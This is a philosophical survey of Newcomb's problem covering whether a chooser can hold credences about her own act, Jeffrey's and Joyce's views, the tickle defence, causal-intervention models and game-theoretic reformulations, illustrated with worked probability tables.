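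Schmidt recommends one-boxing because he thinks the player influences what the dwarfs wrote the day before. He admits that a dwarf technician would say that one arrangement of particles caused both the forecast and the choice. To support his own description, he imagines robots that kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the $1,000. He thinks a court would convict a player who knew this and took the money. Her lawyer could reply that the victim was already dead when she reached for the money, and that leaving it would not have brought the victim back. This is the two-boxer's argument, so the trial does not settle the dispute. Slezak objects that Schmidt has supplied only the impression of backward causation. That seems right, but the game can take place without backward causation.

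Schmidt had not worked out in detail how a species of dwarfs could meet all his requirements, even under Newton's laws. Physicists usually interpret quantum mechanics as indeterministic, although Schmidt points out that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is deterministic.

### Whether the problem needs a real case

Defenders of the problem can also reply that a thought experiment need not be realisable. Physicists learn from imagining frictionless surfaces, though none exist, and a principle that leads to bad choices in an imaginary case may be a bad principle. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will ever meet such a predictor. The reply would fail if the story contradicted itself, but Nozick's version, in which the predictor can make mistakes, is consistent.

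The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, writing in 2018 in the collection that Arif Ahmed edited, asked whether anyone ever faces a Newcomb problem in real life. As thiagovscoelho reports, he set five conditions, which for the boxes amount to this:

1. Two-boxing pays more than one-boxing, whether the opaque box is full or empty.
2. One-boxing with a full box pays more than two-boxing with an empty one.
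3. The act has no causal influence on the contents.
4. The contents depend probabilistically on the act, a full box going with one-boxing and an empty box with two-boxing.
5. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing.

Bermúdez argued that none of the usual examples meets all five. Against the smoking lesion he used the "tickle defence", which holds that a person who already knows what she wants learns nothing more from acting on it. Nozick had noticed this flaw in his own example of the two possible fathers. David Lewis had objected that people do not always know their own motives. Bermúdez answered that a person facing a Newcomb problem must know her own payoffs, and that these already include the wish to smoke. Philosophers still dispute whether the defence works in general. Some have used mathematical models of deliberation against it. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential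 and Causal Decision Theory* that it succeeds for some adequate models, though he calls his proposal modest.

The tickle defence is weaker in Newcomb's problem itself, because one-boxers and two-boxers want the same money. A chooser cannot tell from her payoffs whether she will take one box or both.

Lewis had also argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem if each prisoner is confident that the other reasons in the same way. Bermúdez replied that players in a true prisoner's dilemma choose independently, and that this confidence is incompatible with independence. His reply may show that Lewis changed the game, but the changed game could still be a Newcomb problem.

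Bermúdez found the voting example harder to answer. Ahmed had suggested that a person who finds voting inconvenient, and knows that one vote will not decide the result, may still treat her vote as a sign of how others will vote. He cited a 1992 Canadian referendum in which students planning to vote Yes expected a larger Yes share than those planning to vote No. Bermúdez answered that the first group might have wanted to join the side they thought was winning. He also doubted that staying at home is the better act for people who vote out of loyalty or duty, and he asked for more of the backstory. He challenges anyone who believes in real Newcomb problems to describe one fully enough for others to check it against all five conditions. Neal takes up this challenge with predictors that use statistics or simulation.

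## Whether a person who is deciding can predict her own choice

A chooser who reasons from the predictor's accuracy seems to treat her own act as something to forecast. She thinks that if she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, and she may then wonder how likely she is to take one box. Some philosophers think she cannot sensibly ask this while she is still deciding. If they are right, the conflict between free choice and predictability arises within her own deliberation.

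An act credence is the probability a person assigns, while deliberating, to performing one of her own options. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should do without act credences. Isaac Levi came to the same view, which he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

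Both versions apply only to the choice she is making now. At noon she may think it 70% likely that she will order red wine with dinner, and her friends may go on thinking so all evening. According to the strong thesis, she no longer has a probability for that choice once she starts to make it. Kant may have encouraged this view, because he held that people can see an action either as a natural event or from the standpoint of freedom. But he also wrote that a man would still be free even if others could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, so the thesis is no objection to someone else predicting her choice.

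### A bet on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure a person's degree of belief by the bets she would make. If she thinks $90 is a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, her probability of rain is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45. For small sums, only the ratio of price to payout matters, so she should also think $9 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $20 if it rains.

Spohn argued briefly that this method fails when the bet is on her own act, and Rabinowicz worked out the details. Suppose white wine is worth $4 more to her than red.

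1. Somebody offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. If she buys it and orders red, she makes $5 and gives up $4 worth of enjoyment, so she should buy it.
2. Now suppose that the ticket costs $4 and pays $6. It would make her only $2, which is less than the $4 she would give up, so she should refuse it.
3. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. If the tickets were on rain, she would buy both if her probability were above two-thirds and neither if it were below.
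4. So her willingness to bet on her own order depends on how much she would make, and it does not measure a probability.

The ticket fails as a measuring device because it also works as a bribe.

Levi treats the bet as part of the choice and reaches a stronger conclusion. Let white wine be worth $10 to her and red $6, and let a ticket that pays $5 if she orders *white* cost $4.90. She now has four options:

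| | Buy the ticket | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Order white** | $10.10 | $10 |
| **Order red** | $1.10 | $6 |

She does best to buy the ticket and order white. This is true at any price below $5, so she would pay almost the full $5 prize for the ticket, and her betting rate for ordering white is 1. If her probability equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white. Levi holds that an option is available to a person only if she has not ruled out taking it, so ordering red is no longer available to her. By the same reasoning, a rational person would never have an irrational option to reject, and there would be nothing for principles of choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has an act credence.

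Rabinowicz accepts that bets cannot measure act credences but attributes this to the method of measurement. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win $1,000,000 by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it is supposed to measure, but he has that confidence before anyone offers the bet.

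Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the choice. The chooser agrees to a price for a ticket on her ordering red without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. She gains from ordering red if she is the buyer and from not ordering it if she is the seller, so while she has no idea which she will be, the bet gives her no new reason to do either. If she is cautious enough to prepare for the worse case, she will agree only to a price that matches her probability of ordering red. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, but the example shows that act credences could have some connection with betting.

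One objection to Levi's version of the argument is that a person might not be sure she would order white after buying a ticket that pays if she does, and might then refuse to pay nearly the full prize for it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replies that "buy the ticket and order white" is a single option under her control, so there is no room for this doubt. If she considers the bet separately from the order, he says, she is no longer deliberating about the order. He also weakens his claim, accepting that the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. Without that assumption, a person can have credences about her own acts without contradicting herself, though he thinks they would be useless to her.

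Hájek's better objection is that certainty doesn't remove an option. Someone who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white. Knowing that something won't happen doesn't make it impossible, just as a predictor that never errs need not be infallible. Hájek adds that a person may be sure she will choose rationally and still need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational.

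### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn's other argument, which doesn't mention bets, is that a decision maker "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". If the probability of an act makes no difference to how good the act is, a theory of choice has no reason to include it. Newcomb's problem seems to support this. The expected-utility argument uses R and the prizes, and the dominance argument uses only the prizes, so neither uses the probability that the chooser will take one box.

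Rabinowicz answers that act credences can still help a person deliberate. Someone who thinks she is very unlikely to take an unattractive option need not spend much time on it. Act credences also explain why some people cannot settle on a choice. In a case that Gibbard and Harper made well known, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and is waiting there. Whenever he inclines towards either city, he thinks it more likely that Death is there, so the other looks better. Hájek points to Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation as repeatedly revising one's act credences until one of them is close to 1.

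Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate. That is a fair defence of leaving a person's credences about her own acts out of the formula for choosing, but she can still have those credences even if the formula doesn't use them.

Another problem with the strong thesis is that it makes opinions disappear without any new evidence. In Hájek's example, a diner in the afternoon gives a probability of one-half to his ordering red wine that evening, but at seven o'clock he no longer has a probability for it, because he has started to choose. Related opinions disappear too. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, he can have no opinion about how likely she is to worry.

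Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, and she is now pacing the garden with new evidence. She remembers the old figure but no longer stands by it, and she doesn't yet have a new one. They think that whether to call 75% her current credence is mostly a choice of words, and that the same is true of many disputes about act credences.

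Liu and Price think the thesis that a person cannot predict a choice while making it is more than a verbal point. A person who is asked whether she believes it is raining normally answers by looking at the weather, without examining her own mind. Philosophers call this "transparency", and Liu and Price think it holds for action too. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast *today*, he can only decide again, because he has no separate prediction to give her. His phone, which is not making the decision, might have enough data on his habits to estimate a probability.

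Choosing different words does not settle what a person should do with a poor record of keeping her resolutions. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova (2016) considers someone who is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. She compares this person with a runner who will certainly train but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in a lottery for entries. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, even though the first runner can decide not to give up and the second has no control over the lottery. Vavova thinks the first runner should use her record to plan, perhaps by finding people to support her, but should not treat giving up as something that will merely happen to her.

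This seems more plausible than the strong thesis. The runner has the 30% figure and uses it, so deliberation has not removed it. But she can't decide what to do by consulting it, because it describes how she has made such decisions before.

### What the thesis would do to Newcomb's problem

Levi thinks that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. As he describes it, the chooser knows how likely each act is given each forecast, but she needs to know how likely each forecast is given each act. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people it expects to one-box and 99% of those it expects to two-box. If half of all forecasts are of one-boxing, 99% of one-boxers find a full box. If one forecast in 100 is of one-boxing, only half of one-boxers do, because as many of them were forecast to two-box as to one-box. She therefore needs a probability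 for the forecast itself. From that she can work out how likely she is to one-box, which is the kind of probability Levi says she should not have.

His objection does not apply if the story instead gives the accuracy as R, the probability that the forecast was right given the act, because EDT needs probabilities of that form. At R = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, and neither calculation uses the agent's credence about which act she will choose. Rabinowicz argues more generally that EDT needs only probabilities *conditional* on acts.

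The ratio definition of conditional probability, which Maitzen and Wilson relied on, would again require the person to have a credence about her act. But Hájek has long argued that conditional probabilities do not need this definition. For example, the probability of an act given that act is 1, even if nobody has a probability for the act itself. The strong thesis would therefore rule out Jeffrey's original form of EDT, in which every proposition about an act has a probability, but not the calculation that recommends one-boxing.

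CDT is affected in a less obvious way. Let p be the chooser's act credence for one-boxing and q her probability that the opaque box is full. At R = 0.99 these are linked:

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

If she has a value for q, she can calculate p. A supporter of the strong thesis must therefore say that she has no value for q, the probability that the box is full, and without it she cannot calculate CDT's expected value for either act. Hájek uses cases like this to argue that CDT needs act credences. In Newcomb's problem, however, she can rank the two acts without q, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

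So even if Spohn and Levi are right, both standard arguments still hold. Their thesis limits what the chooser can believe while she deliberates, but it does not stop her from using R.

### Jeffrey's renunciation

Richard Jeffrey published his theory, EDT, in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, and Newcomb's problem later persuaded many philosophers to abandon it. For some years he accepted the problem as a real decision, agreed that two-boxing was right, and tried to revise EDT so that it recommended two-boxing. In his later chapter *Decision*, he denied that Newcomb's problem was a decision.

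He gave two reasons. The first is that the story gives the chooser too much information. Suppose she knows that the box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, and also that 99% of people with a full box take only that box. These figures fix the odds that she will one-box:

P(one-boxing) ÷ P(two-boxing) = (0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99) = 1

She must therefore think that she is exactly 50% likely to one-box for as long as she accepts the figures. But deciding would move that probability close to 0% or 100%. In an ordinary decision, the first two figures stay fixed and the third can change. The third can also change in Newcomb's problem, because R fixes only the first two. If she becomes 90% sure that she will one-box, the third figure rises to 99.9% without contradiction. Jeffrey's first reason therefore counts only against versions of the story that fix the accuracy in both directions.

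Jeffrey's second reason was that when a person sees her act as a cause, the probability of the effect given the act stays the same as she becomes more or less likely to perform it. If that probability changes, something else is influencing both the act and the supposed effect.

His example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jeffrey supposes that a smoker has a 30% chance of having the bad form of the gene:

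| | Bad form (0.3) | Good form (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that she continues smoking** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of cancer, whether or not she continues** | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Before she knows which form she has, her probability of cancer is about 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so quitting looks like good news. If she learned that she had the bad form, the probability would be 20% whether she continued or quit, and with the good form it would be 1%. The difference comes only from her not knowing which form she has.

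Jeffrey concluded that she is not really choosing. Her genes have already set the odds that she will continue at either 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, and she cannot choose which. She is not so much making up her mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". He thought Newcomb's chooser is in the same position, although this is harder to see because anyone can obviously take one box or two.

This conclusion is too strong for someone whose gene works through her deliberation. If the good form of the gene leaves her as likely to quit as to continue, whether she quits may still depend on how much she cares about the expense and what her friends think. Jeffrey himself describes those influences as playing out in many small steps towards the final act, a process that a compatibilist would call deciding.

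### Joyce's reply

Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey had misunderstood an agent's beliefs about her own acts, which are closely tied to the causes of those acts. An agent who decides to take both boxes becomes confident that she will take both, and her confidence is accurate because the decision causes the act. Her decision gives her evidence about her act that outweighs any she had before.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) describes the model of deliberation behind this reply. The chooser's confidence that she will decide to one-box rises and falls with how good one-boxing seems to her. This would ordinarily be wishful thinking, but here her belief helps to make itself true, so she has evidence for it at every step. Joyce adopts the philosopher David Velleman's idea that people are free to believe what they like about such matters, and concludes that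 a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do". This freedom covers only acts that she is deciding on now and that she thinks depend on her decision alone.

Liu and Price do not think a person can ignore evidence about what she will choose just because her prediction would be self-fulfilling. They imagine a coin with a sentence on each side that reads "The coin has landed with this side up." Whichever sentence is visible after the toss must be true, but there can still be good evidence beforehand that the coin is biased. Their own explanation, transparency, is that a person who is deciding has stopped asking what she is likely to do and is asking what to do, and her past choices don't answer that question.

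They also argue that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Joyce holds that deliberation produces predictions and Levi that it excludes them, because Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do and Levi does not. Both deny that a person should decide what to do by estimating what she will do. This explains their dispute convincingly, but it does not cover Jeffrey, who doubted that the chooser in Newcomb's problem is deciding at all.

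### One chooser facing a 99% predictor

Suppose a chooser facing R = 0.99 knows that 80% of people like her take one box. She starts with that figure as her act credence, becomes undecided, leans towards two-boxing and finally settles on it. If R stays fixed, her other opinions change as follows:

| Stage | Act credence for one-boxing | Probability that the box is full | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
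|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts from the record** | 0.80 | 0.794 | $794,000 | $795,000 |
| **Undecided** | 0.50 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **Leans towards two boxes** | 0.10 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| **Settles on two boxes** | 0 | 0.010 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

EDT's figures stay at $990,000 and $11,000 throughout.

The probability of a full box given one-boxing has stayed at 0.99, so by Jeffrey's test she is treating her act as a cause of what is in the box, though in the story it isn't. If that probability did change, the predictor's accuracy would no longer be 0.99 for her. Either way, she would not be in the situation that the story describes.

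His test is unreliable, though. Suppose two sealed envelopes each hold a red or a black card, and the colours match 99 times in 100. A series of hints about the first card may change someone's opinion of both cards, while the probability that the second is red given that the first is red stays at 0.99. Nobody would think that one card's colour causes the other's. So the chooser can keep R fixed without believing that her act causes the box to be filled.

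Jeffrey could answer that hints are evidence from outside, while the chooser's opinion changes because she is deciding. On Joyce's account, the chooser began with good evidence that she would one-box, and by deciding to two-box she gave herself better evidence that she wouldn't. Since the predictor is accurate, making up her mind also gives her excellent evidence about what the predictor put in a box yesterday. That is odd, but one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept it.

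She can make herself confident that she will take both boxes, or that she will take only one. But given R, she cannot be confident that she will take both and also that the opaque box is full.

Joyce therefore has the stronger argument about whether this is a decision, at least if freedom means control by one's own deliberation. He hasn't shown that both acts are open to her given the past, and a person in a deterministic world could have every belief in the table. He also hasn't refuted one-boxing. Although he takes the restored problem to be a counterexample to EDT, a follower of EDT can use the same freedom to settle on one box and then expect, with good reason, to find it full.

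### The tickle defence

Some supporters of EDT hoped to avoid the counterexample by using the tickle defence to show that EDT recommends two-boxing after all. For a smoker, the "tickle" is a craving that the lesion causes. Once she has noticed it, lighting up tells her nothing more about the lesion:

P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving and not smoking)

Once a person notices her craving, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT has no reason to advise against smoking. Nobody feels a craving for two boxes, however, so in Newcomb's problem the defence needs the chooser to notice something else.

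Ellery Eells suggested in 1984 that a person who is deciding can notice the course of her own deliberation. As Rabinowicz explains, taking one box looks like good news at first, so she becomes more likely to do it and more confident that the box is full. As she learns more about her own inclination, actually taking one box adds less and less to what she knows. Eells argued that the values evidential decision theory assigns to her options eventually approach those assigned by causal decision theory, and that she ends up preferring to take both boxes.

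One of Jeffrey's models shows how much self-knowledge this takes. The chooser and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. Her ticket determines what she does, and the predictor's determines the forecast. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely, and as she deliberates she becomes surer of what the urn holds. The sums are the same as if she had watched n tickets come out of the urn, each going back in afterwards, and all of them had said "1":

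| Tickets seen, all "1" | Probability that she one-boxes | P(full given one-boxing) | P(full given two-boxing) | EDT's margin for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | $332,333 |
| **97** | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 | $9,000 |
| **997** | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | $0 |
| **9,997** | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | −$900 |

At first her act is good evidence about the urn and therefore about the forecast. Later she knows the urn so well that her act adds almost no evidence, and beyond 997 tickets evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends two-boxing.

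By then she is more than 99.9% sure that she will take one box, so she has practically made up her mind when she is advised to take two. If she follows the advice, she makes the last-minute switch that some of Gardner's readers planned, and Nozick's predictor would have foreseen it. The switch can work in the urn model because the predictor there knows only her general tendency. Nozick's predictor forecasts her final decision, and Neal's condition that nothing else she knows should affect R excludes this sort of private knowledge. In the last row of the table, the forecast is almost certain to be right if she takes one box and almost certain to be wrong if she takes two.

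The tickle defence works when the predictor relies on something the chooser can observe in herself before she acts. It can explain why a smoker with a craving should not worry about the evidence her next cigarette provides, but it does not make evidential decision theory recommend two-boxing when, given everything she has noticed, the predictor's accuracy stays at 0.99 for both choices.

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested, more radically, that a person's present choice may be evidence about the past for other people, or for herself later, but not for her while she is making it. If he is right, the predictor's record gives her no reason to take one box, however little she knows about her own inclinations. But Ramsey's remark does not explain why she should ignore the link between choice and prediction. She knows that other one-boxers nearly always find a full box, and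 being the person who is choosing does not by itself make her an exception.

### What free deliberation hides from other people

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the thesis that if an agent is free to choose among her options, nobody can *always* predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she leaves nothing to chance. This thesis is weaker than Levi's because it allows that a person can sometimes predict her own choices, but stronger because it also applies to predictions that other people make about her.

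The argument is a version of the paradox of predictability. A machine predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy, including those of a contrarian called Bob, as long as he does not see its prediction. If he does see it, he avoids any act the machine gives a probability of at least 50% and performs any act it gives a lower one. Askell finds it implausible that Bob cannot rebel against somebody else's prediction, and thinks it unsatisfactory to say that he and the machine would somehow never manage to communicate. She is therefore inclined to accept the limit on prediction, and doubts that it should worry anyone much, since it applies when a prediction affects the predicted act.

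The machine with two lights defeats forecasts in the same way, so the limit probably comes from the feedback and has little to do with free will. Now suppose Bob is also the predictor, and that he is good at forecasting his own acts and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he forecasts. Askell suggests that he might be unable to defy his own forecast, because he may not be able to avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting. If he changed his mind at the last moment, he would also form a new prediction.

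Askell also uses Bob to dispute Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do this, so I should". Askell replies that if Bob enjoys defying expectations, including his own, then what he expects to do affects how much he will enjoy doing it, and he can reasonably take that expectation into account. Newcomb's chooser has no such motive, since she cares only about the money. Even Bob could face the boxes with R = 0.99 if he cared only about the money and nobody told him the forecast.

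## Free choice as an intervention in a causal model

Modelling a free act as an intervention means that the predictor's accuracy R is no longer guaranteed. A small causal diagram shows how much accuracy is lost.

### Learning of an act and setting it

The smallest useful diagram has three variables, with arrows from causes to effects:

forecast ← disposition → act

The disposition is whatever inclines the chooser towards one box or two. It produces her act, and the predictor bases the forecast on an imperfect reading of it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why the model needs this third variable. The forecast and the act are correlated, but an arrow between them in either direction would misrepresent the causes, since changing one would not change the other.

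Suppose that 1,000 people play, that half of them have a disposition to one-box, that everybody acts on her disposition, and that the predictor misreads one disposition in ten:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **500 one-boxers** | 450 | 50 |
| **500 two-boxers** | 50 | 450 |

Conditioning on one-boxing means looking only at the first row, where 450 of the 500 boxes are full, a proportion of 0.9. In the second row the proportion is 0.1. To intervene, the modeller deletes the arrow from disposition to act and makes all 1,000 people take one box, whatever their dispositions. This doesn't change their dispositions or the forecasts, so 500 of the 1,000 boxes are full. The number is the same if the modeller makes everyone take both boxes.

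| | P(full), one-boxing | P(full), two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning on the act** | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| **Intervening on the act** | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The 0.5 reflects the mix of people who play. If 80% of them were disposed to one-box, intervening would give a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for both acts, and two-boxing would still be $1,000 ahead. A better predictor widens the gap between the two methods. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a common cause with probability p completely fixes two variables. Learning that one has occurred makes the other certain, but making the first occur by intervention leaves the other at probability p.

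Critics object that intervening on the choice makes the predictor less accurate. When the modeller makes all 1,000 people one-box, only 500 of the forecasts are right, so the predictor's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that an agent who follows CDT treats her own action as "totally independent of all causal influence", and attributes this error to a model of the problem that leaves out how she decides. *Decision theory*, a blog post about the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, adds that such an agent has to treat the forecast as independent of what she will do.

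The loss of accuracy follows from the method itself. MacDermott and colleagues note that someone could estimate the effect of an intervention with a randomised trial that assigns acts to people like the chooser, but only if the predictor could not foresee the assignments. An intervention on the act is therefore unpredictable by definition. If a free choice has to be an intervention in this sense, nobody can predict free choices, and the two assumptions conflict by definition alone.

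A two-boxer can answer that the 0.5 is not an estimate of how often the predictor is right about people who choose in the normal way. Suppose people who take a certain pill are healthier because they also exercise more. A trial that assigns the pill at random breaks the link with exercise so that researchers can find out what the pill does, without denying that the link exists. In the same way, the intervention shows that taking the clear box as well adds $1,000. But the chooser is not in a trial, and it is fair to ask why she should treat her decision as if she were.

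### Whether a decision is an intervention

One answer is that deciding is an intervention. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT comes from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes their conclusion that the two sides share their normative principles but disagree about causes, since followers of CDT think an intervention occurs when somebody decides and followers of EDT do not. Hitchcock extended the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). If they are right, the dispute over the boxes is fundamentally about free choice, which Gallow denied.

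The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for this view. In the example of the 1,000 players, the disposition completely determines the act, and all the error is in the predictor's reading of the disposition. Nothing else affects the act, so the model has no room for an intervention on it. Yet the players still face a decision, as would a robot whose program determines what it does.

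Suppose instead that random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes send a player's hand to one box regardless of her disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of the disposition. But she has no control over them, and nobody would call them her choices.

The third problem arises when a person is unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.9 and so is her chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 0.1. On both hypotheses, the intervention has no connection with cancer. But learning that she has intervened to smoke makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, which raises her probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would then have a reason not to smoke that has nothing to do with what smoking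 causes, even though she has treated her act as an intervention.

The post proposes returning to an older form of CDT, which weights the possibilities that the box is full or empty by their probabilities before the act. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead without deleting an arrow. This considerably weakens the critics' objection. Deleting the arrow is one way to represent that the act does not affect the forecast, and a two-boxer can make the same claim while accepting that her act has causes and that the predictor knows some of them.

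In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes another defence, according to which an agent must *represent* her choice as free of the causes under consideration, even if it isn't. The reasoning is that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, however unlikely it is that she is making one. This resembles Bar-Hillel and Margalit's advice to behave as if free choice existed.

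One of Stern's examples shows that treating a choice as free from causes does not always yield CDT's verdict. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if he has to. A crystal ball that is never wrong shows you your own front door on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot. If you treat the kick as an intervention and also take account of what the ball showed, kicking seems wise, because it explains the fallen door and lowers the probability of a burglary to 1 in 1,000. But kicking has no influence on which house the burglar picks, so by CDT's standards it gains you nothing.

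To get that verdict, Stern has to treat the fallen door as something set from outside too. The choice must then be independent of both its own causes and what the agent has evidence about. Stern cites as a precedent Ramsey's remark that while a person is making a choice, it is not evidence for her about the past. Assuming this independence is a much stronger idealisation than the one decision problems seemed to start with, since the agent must set aside a connection she has good reason to believe in. Stern does not take a position on whether CDT is right about the door.

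### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford think that talk of causes is unnecessary. They use only the choice and the forecast, and note that the laws of probability allow two ways of breaking up the joint probability of the pair:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

They call a player who reasons from the first formula Fearful, and one who reasons from the second Realist. Let z be the probability that the player one-boxes and q the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. With R = 0.9 in Fearful's game, the two games are:

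| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| **The player sets** | z | z, the same for either forecast |
| **The predictor sets** | Its accuracy for each choice | q |
| **Expected payoff** | $900,000z + $101,000(1 − z) | $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − z) |
| **Best strategy** | One-boxing (z = 1) | Two-boxing (z = 0) |
| **Payoff from it** | $900,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

Nobody can play both games. Suppose the predictor is meant to be perfect, as in Fearful's game, but the player two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, as Realist thinks she can. Some forecasts must then be wrong, so her decision makes the predictor imperfect.

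Wolpert and Benford also consider a player who can choose which game to play. Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000 to her if its predictor is perfect. Realist's game is worth more than that only if q is above 0.999, meaning that the predictor fills the box for practically everyone.

Neal complains that Realist's game discards the predictor's skill, which explains why few two-boxers would recognise themselves in Realist. A diagram with only the act and the forecast cannot show that each is evidence about the other without one influencing the other, but a diagram that includes a disposition can. A two-boxer can therefore describe the population with Fearful's probabilities and still decide by holding q fixed.

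Wolpert and Benford consider it a merit that their analysis doesn't depend on time. They point out that nothing in it changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice, or even if the predictor just watches what the player does. They think the last case makes the difference between the two players starker, because Realist would have to believe that she can hide her choice from an observer.

But leaving out time and causes hides an important difference. Suppose the predictor watches each of the 1,000 players through a dirty window, misjudges one choice in ten, and fills the boxes afterwards. The counts are again 450, 50, 50 and 450, and conditioning on the act again gives 0.9 and 0.1. In the causal diagram, however, an arrow now runs from the act to the forecast, so intervening on the act also gives 0.9 and 0.1. Followers of CDT would take one box from this observer and two from a predictor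 who had read their dispositions the day before. They are responding to a real causal difference between two cases with the same joint probabilities, so their answer does not come from confusing two probability formulas.

### Fourny's two kinds of free choice

Fourny also thinks that the paradox disappears once "free" has a precise meaning. Fourny ascribes *independent free choice* to two-boxers. It requires that, for every option A and every fact Q that the choice could not have caused, Q is true if and only if A > Q ("if the agent did A, Q would be true"). *Contingent free choice* requires only that, for each option, there is a possible world in which the agent takes it. That world may differ from the actual one in other ways, including in its past.

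Fourny matches contingent free choice with one-boxing, but this needs an extra premise. Contingent free choice allows the forecast to differ when the act does, but it doesn't require this. Fourny therefore adds that the forecast is correct in every possible world, so that

A > the predictor forecast A, for every option A

and notes that the addition is optional. Somebody could accept contingent free choice, leave out the addition and take both boxes. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time the addition is simply false, since some forecasts are wrong in the actual world. It is the infallible predictor that produces the verdict here, and the weaker kind of freedom only makes room for it.

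Fourny's interest in the definitions comes partly from physics. Several proofs conclude that no theory could predict measurements better than quantum theory does. They assume that an experimenter's choice of what to measure is independent of everything the choice could not affect. The proofs would not apply to a theory in which experimenters have only contingent free choice.

The same idea leads to a different kind of game theory. Suppose Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf or keep it. If he keeps it, both get 0. If he hands it over, Mary can pay, which gives each of them 1, or leave without paying, which gives her 2 and him −1. The usual analysis works backwards, starting with Mary's choice. She would do better not to pay, and Peter foresees this, so he keeps the loaf.

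Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, ask instead which outcome could still happen if both players had known all along that it would:

1. Suppose the outcome is that Mary leaves without paying. Peter would have known this and kept the loaf, so this outcome undermines itself.
2. If Peter hands over the loaf, then, the only outcome left is that Mary pays.
3. Peter prefers 1 to 0, so he hands it over, and Mary pays.

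They prove that exactly one outcome survives this kind of reasoning in every finite game in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome would be better for every player. The usual analysis does not guarantee this second property, as the unsold loaf shows.

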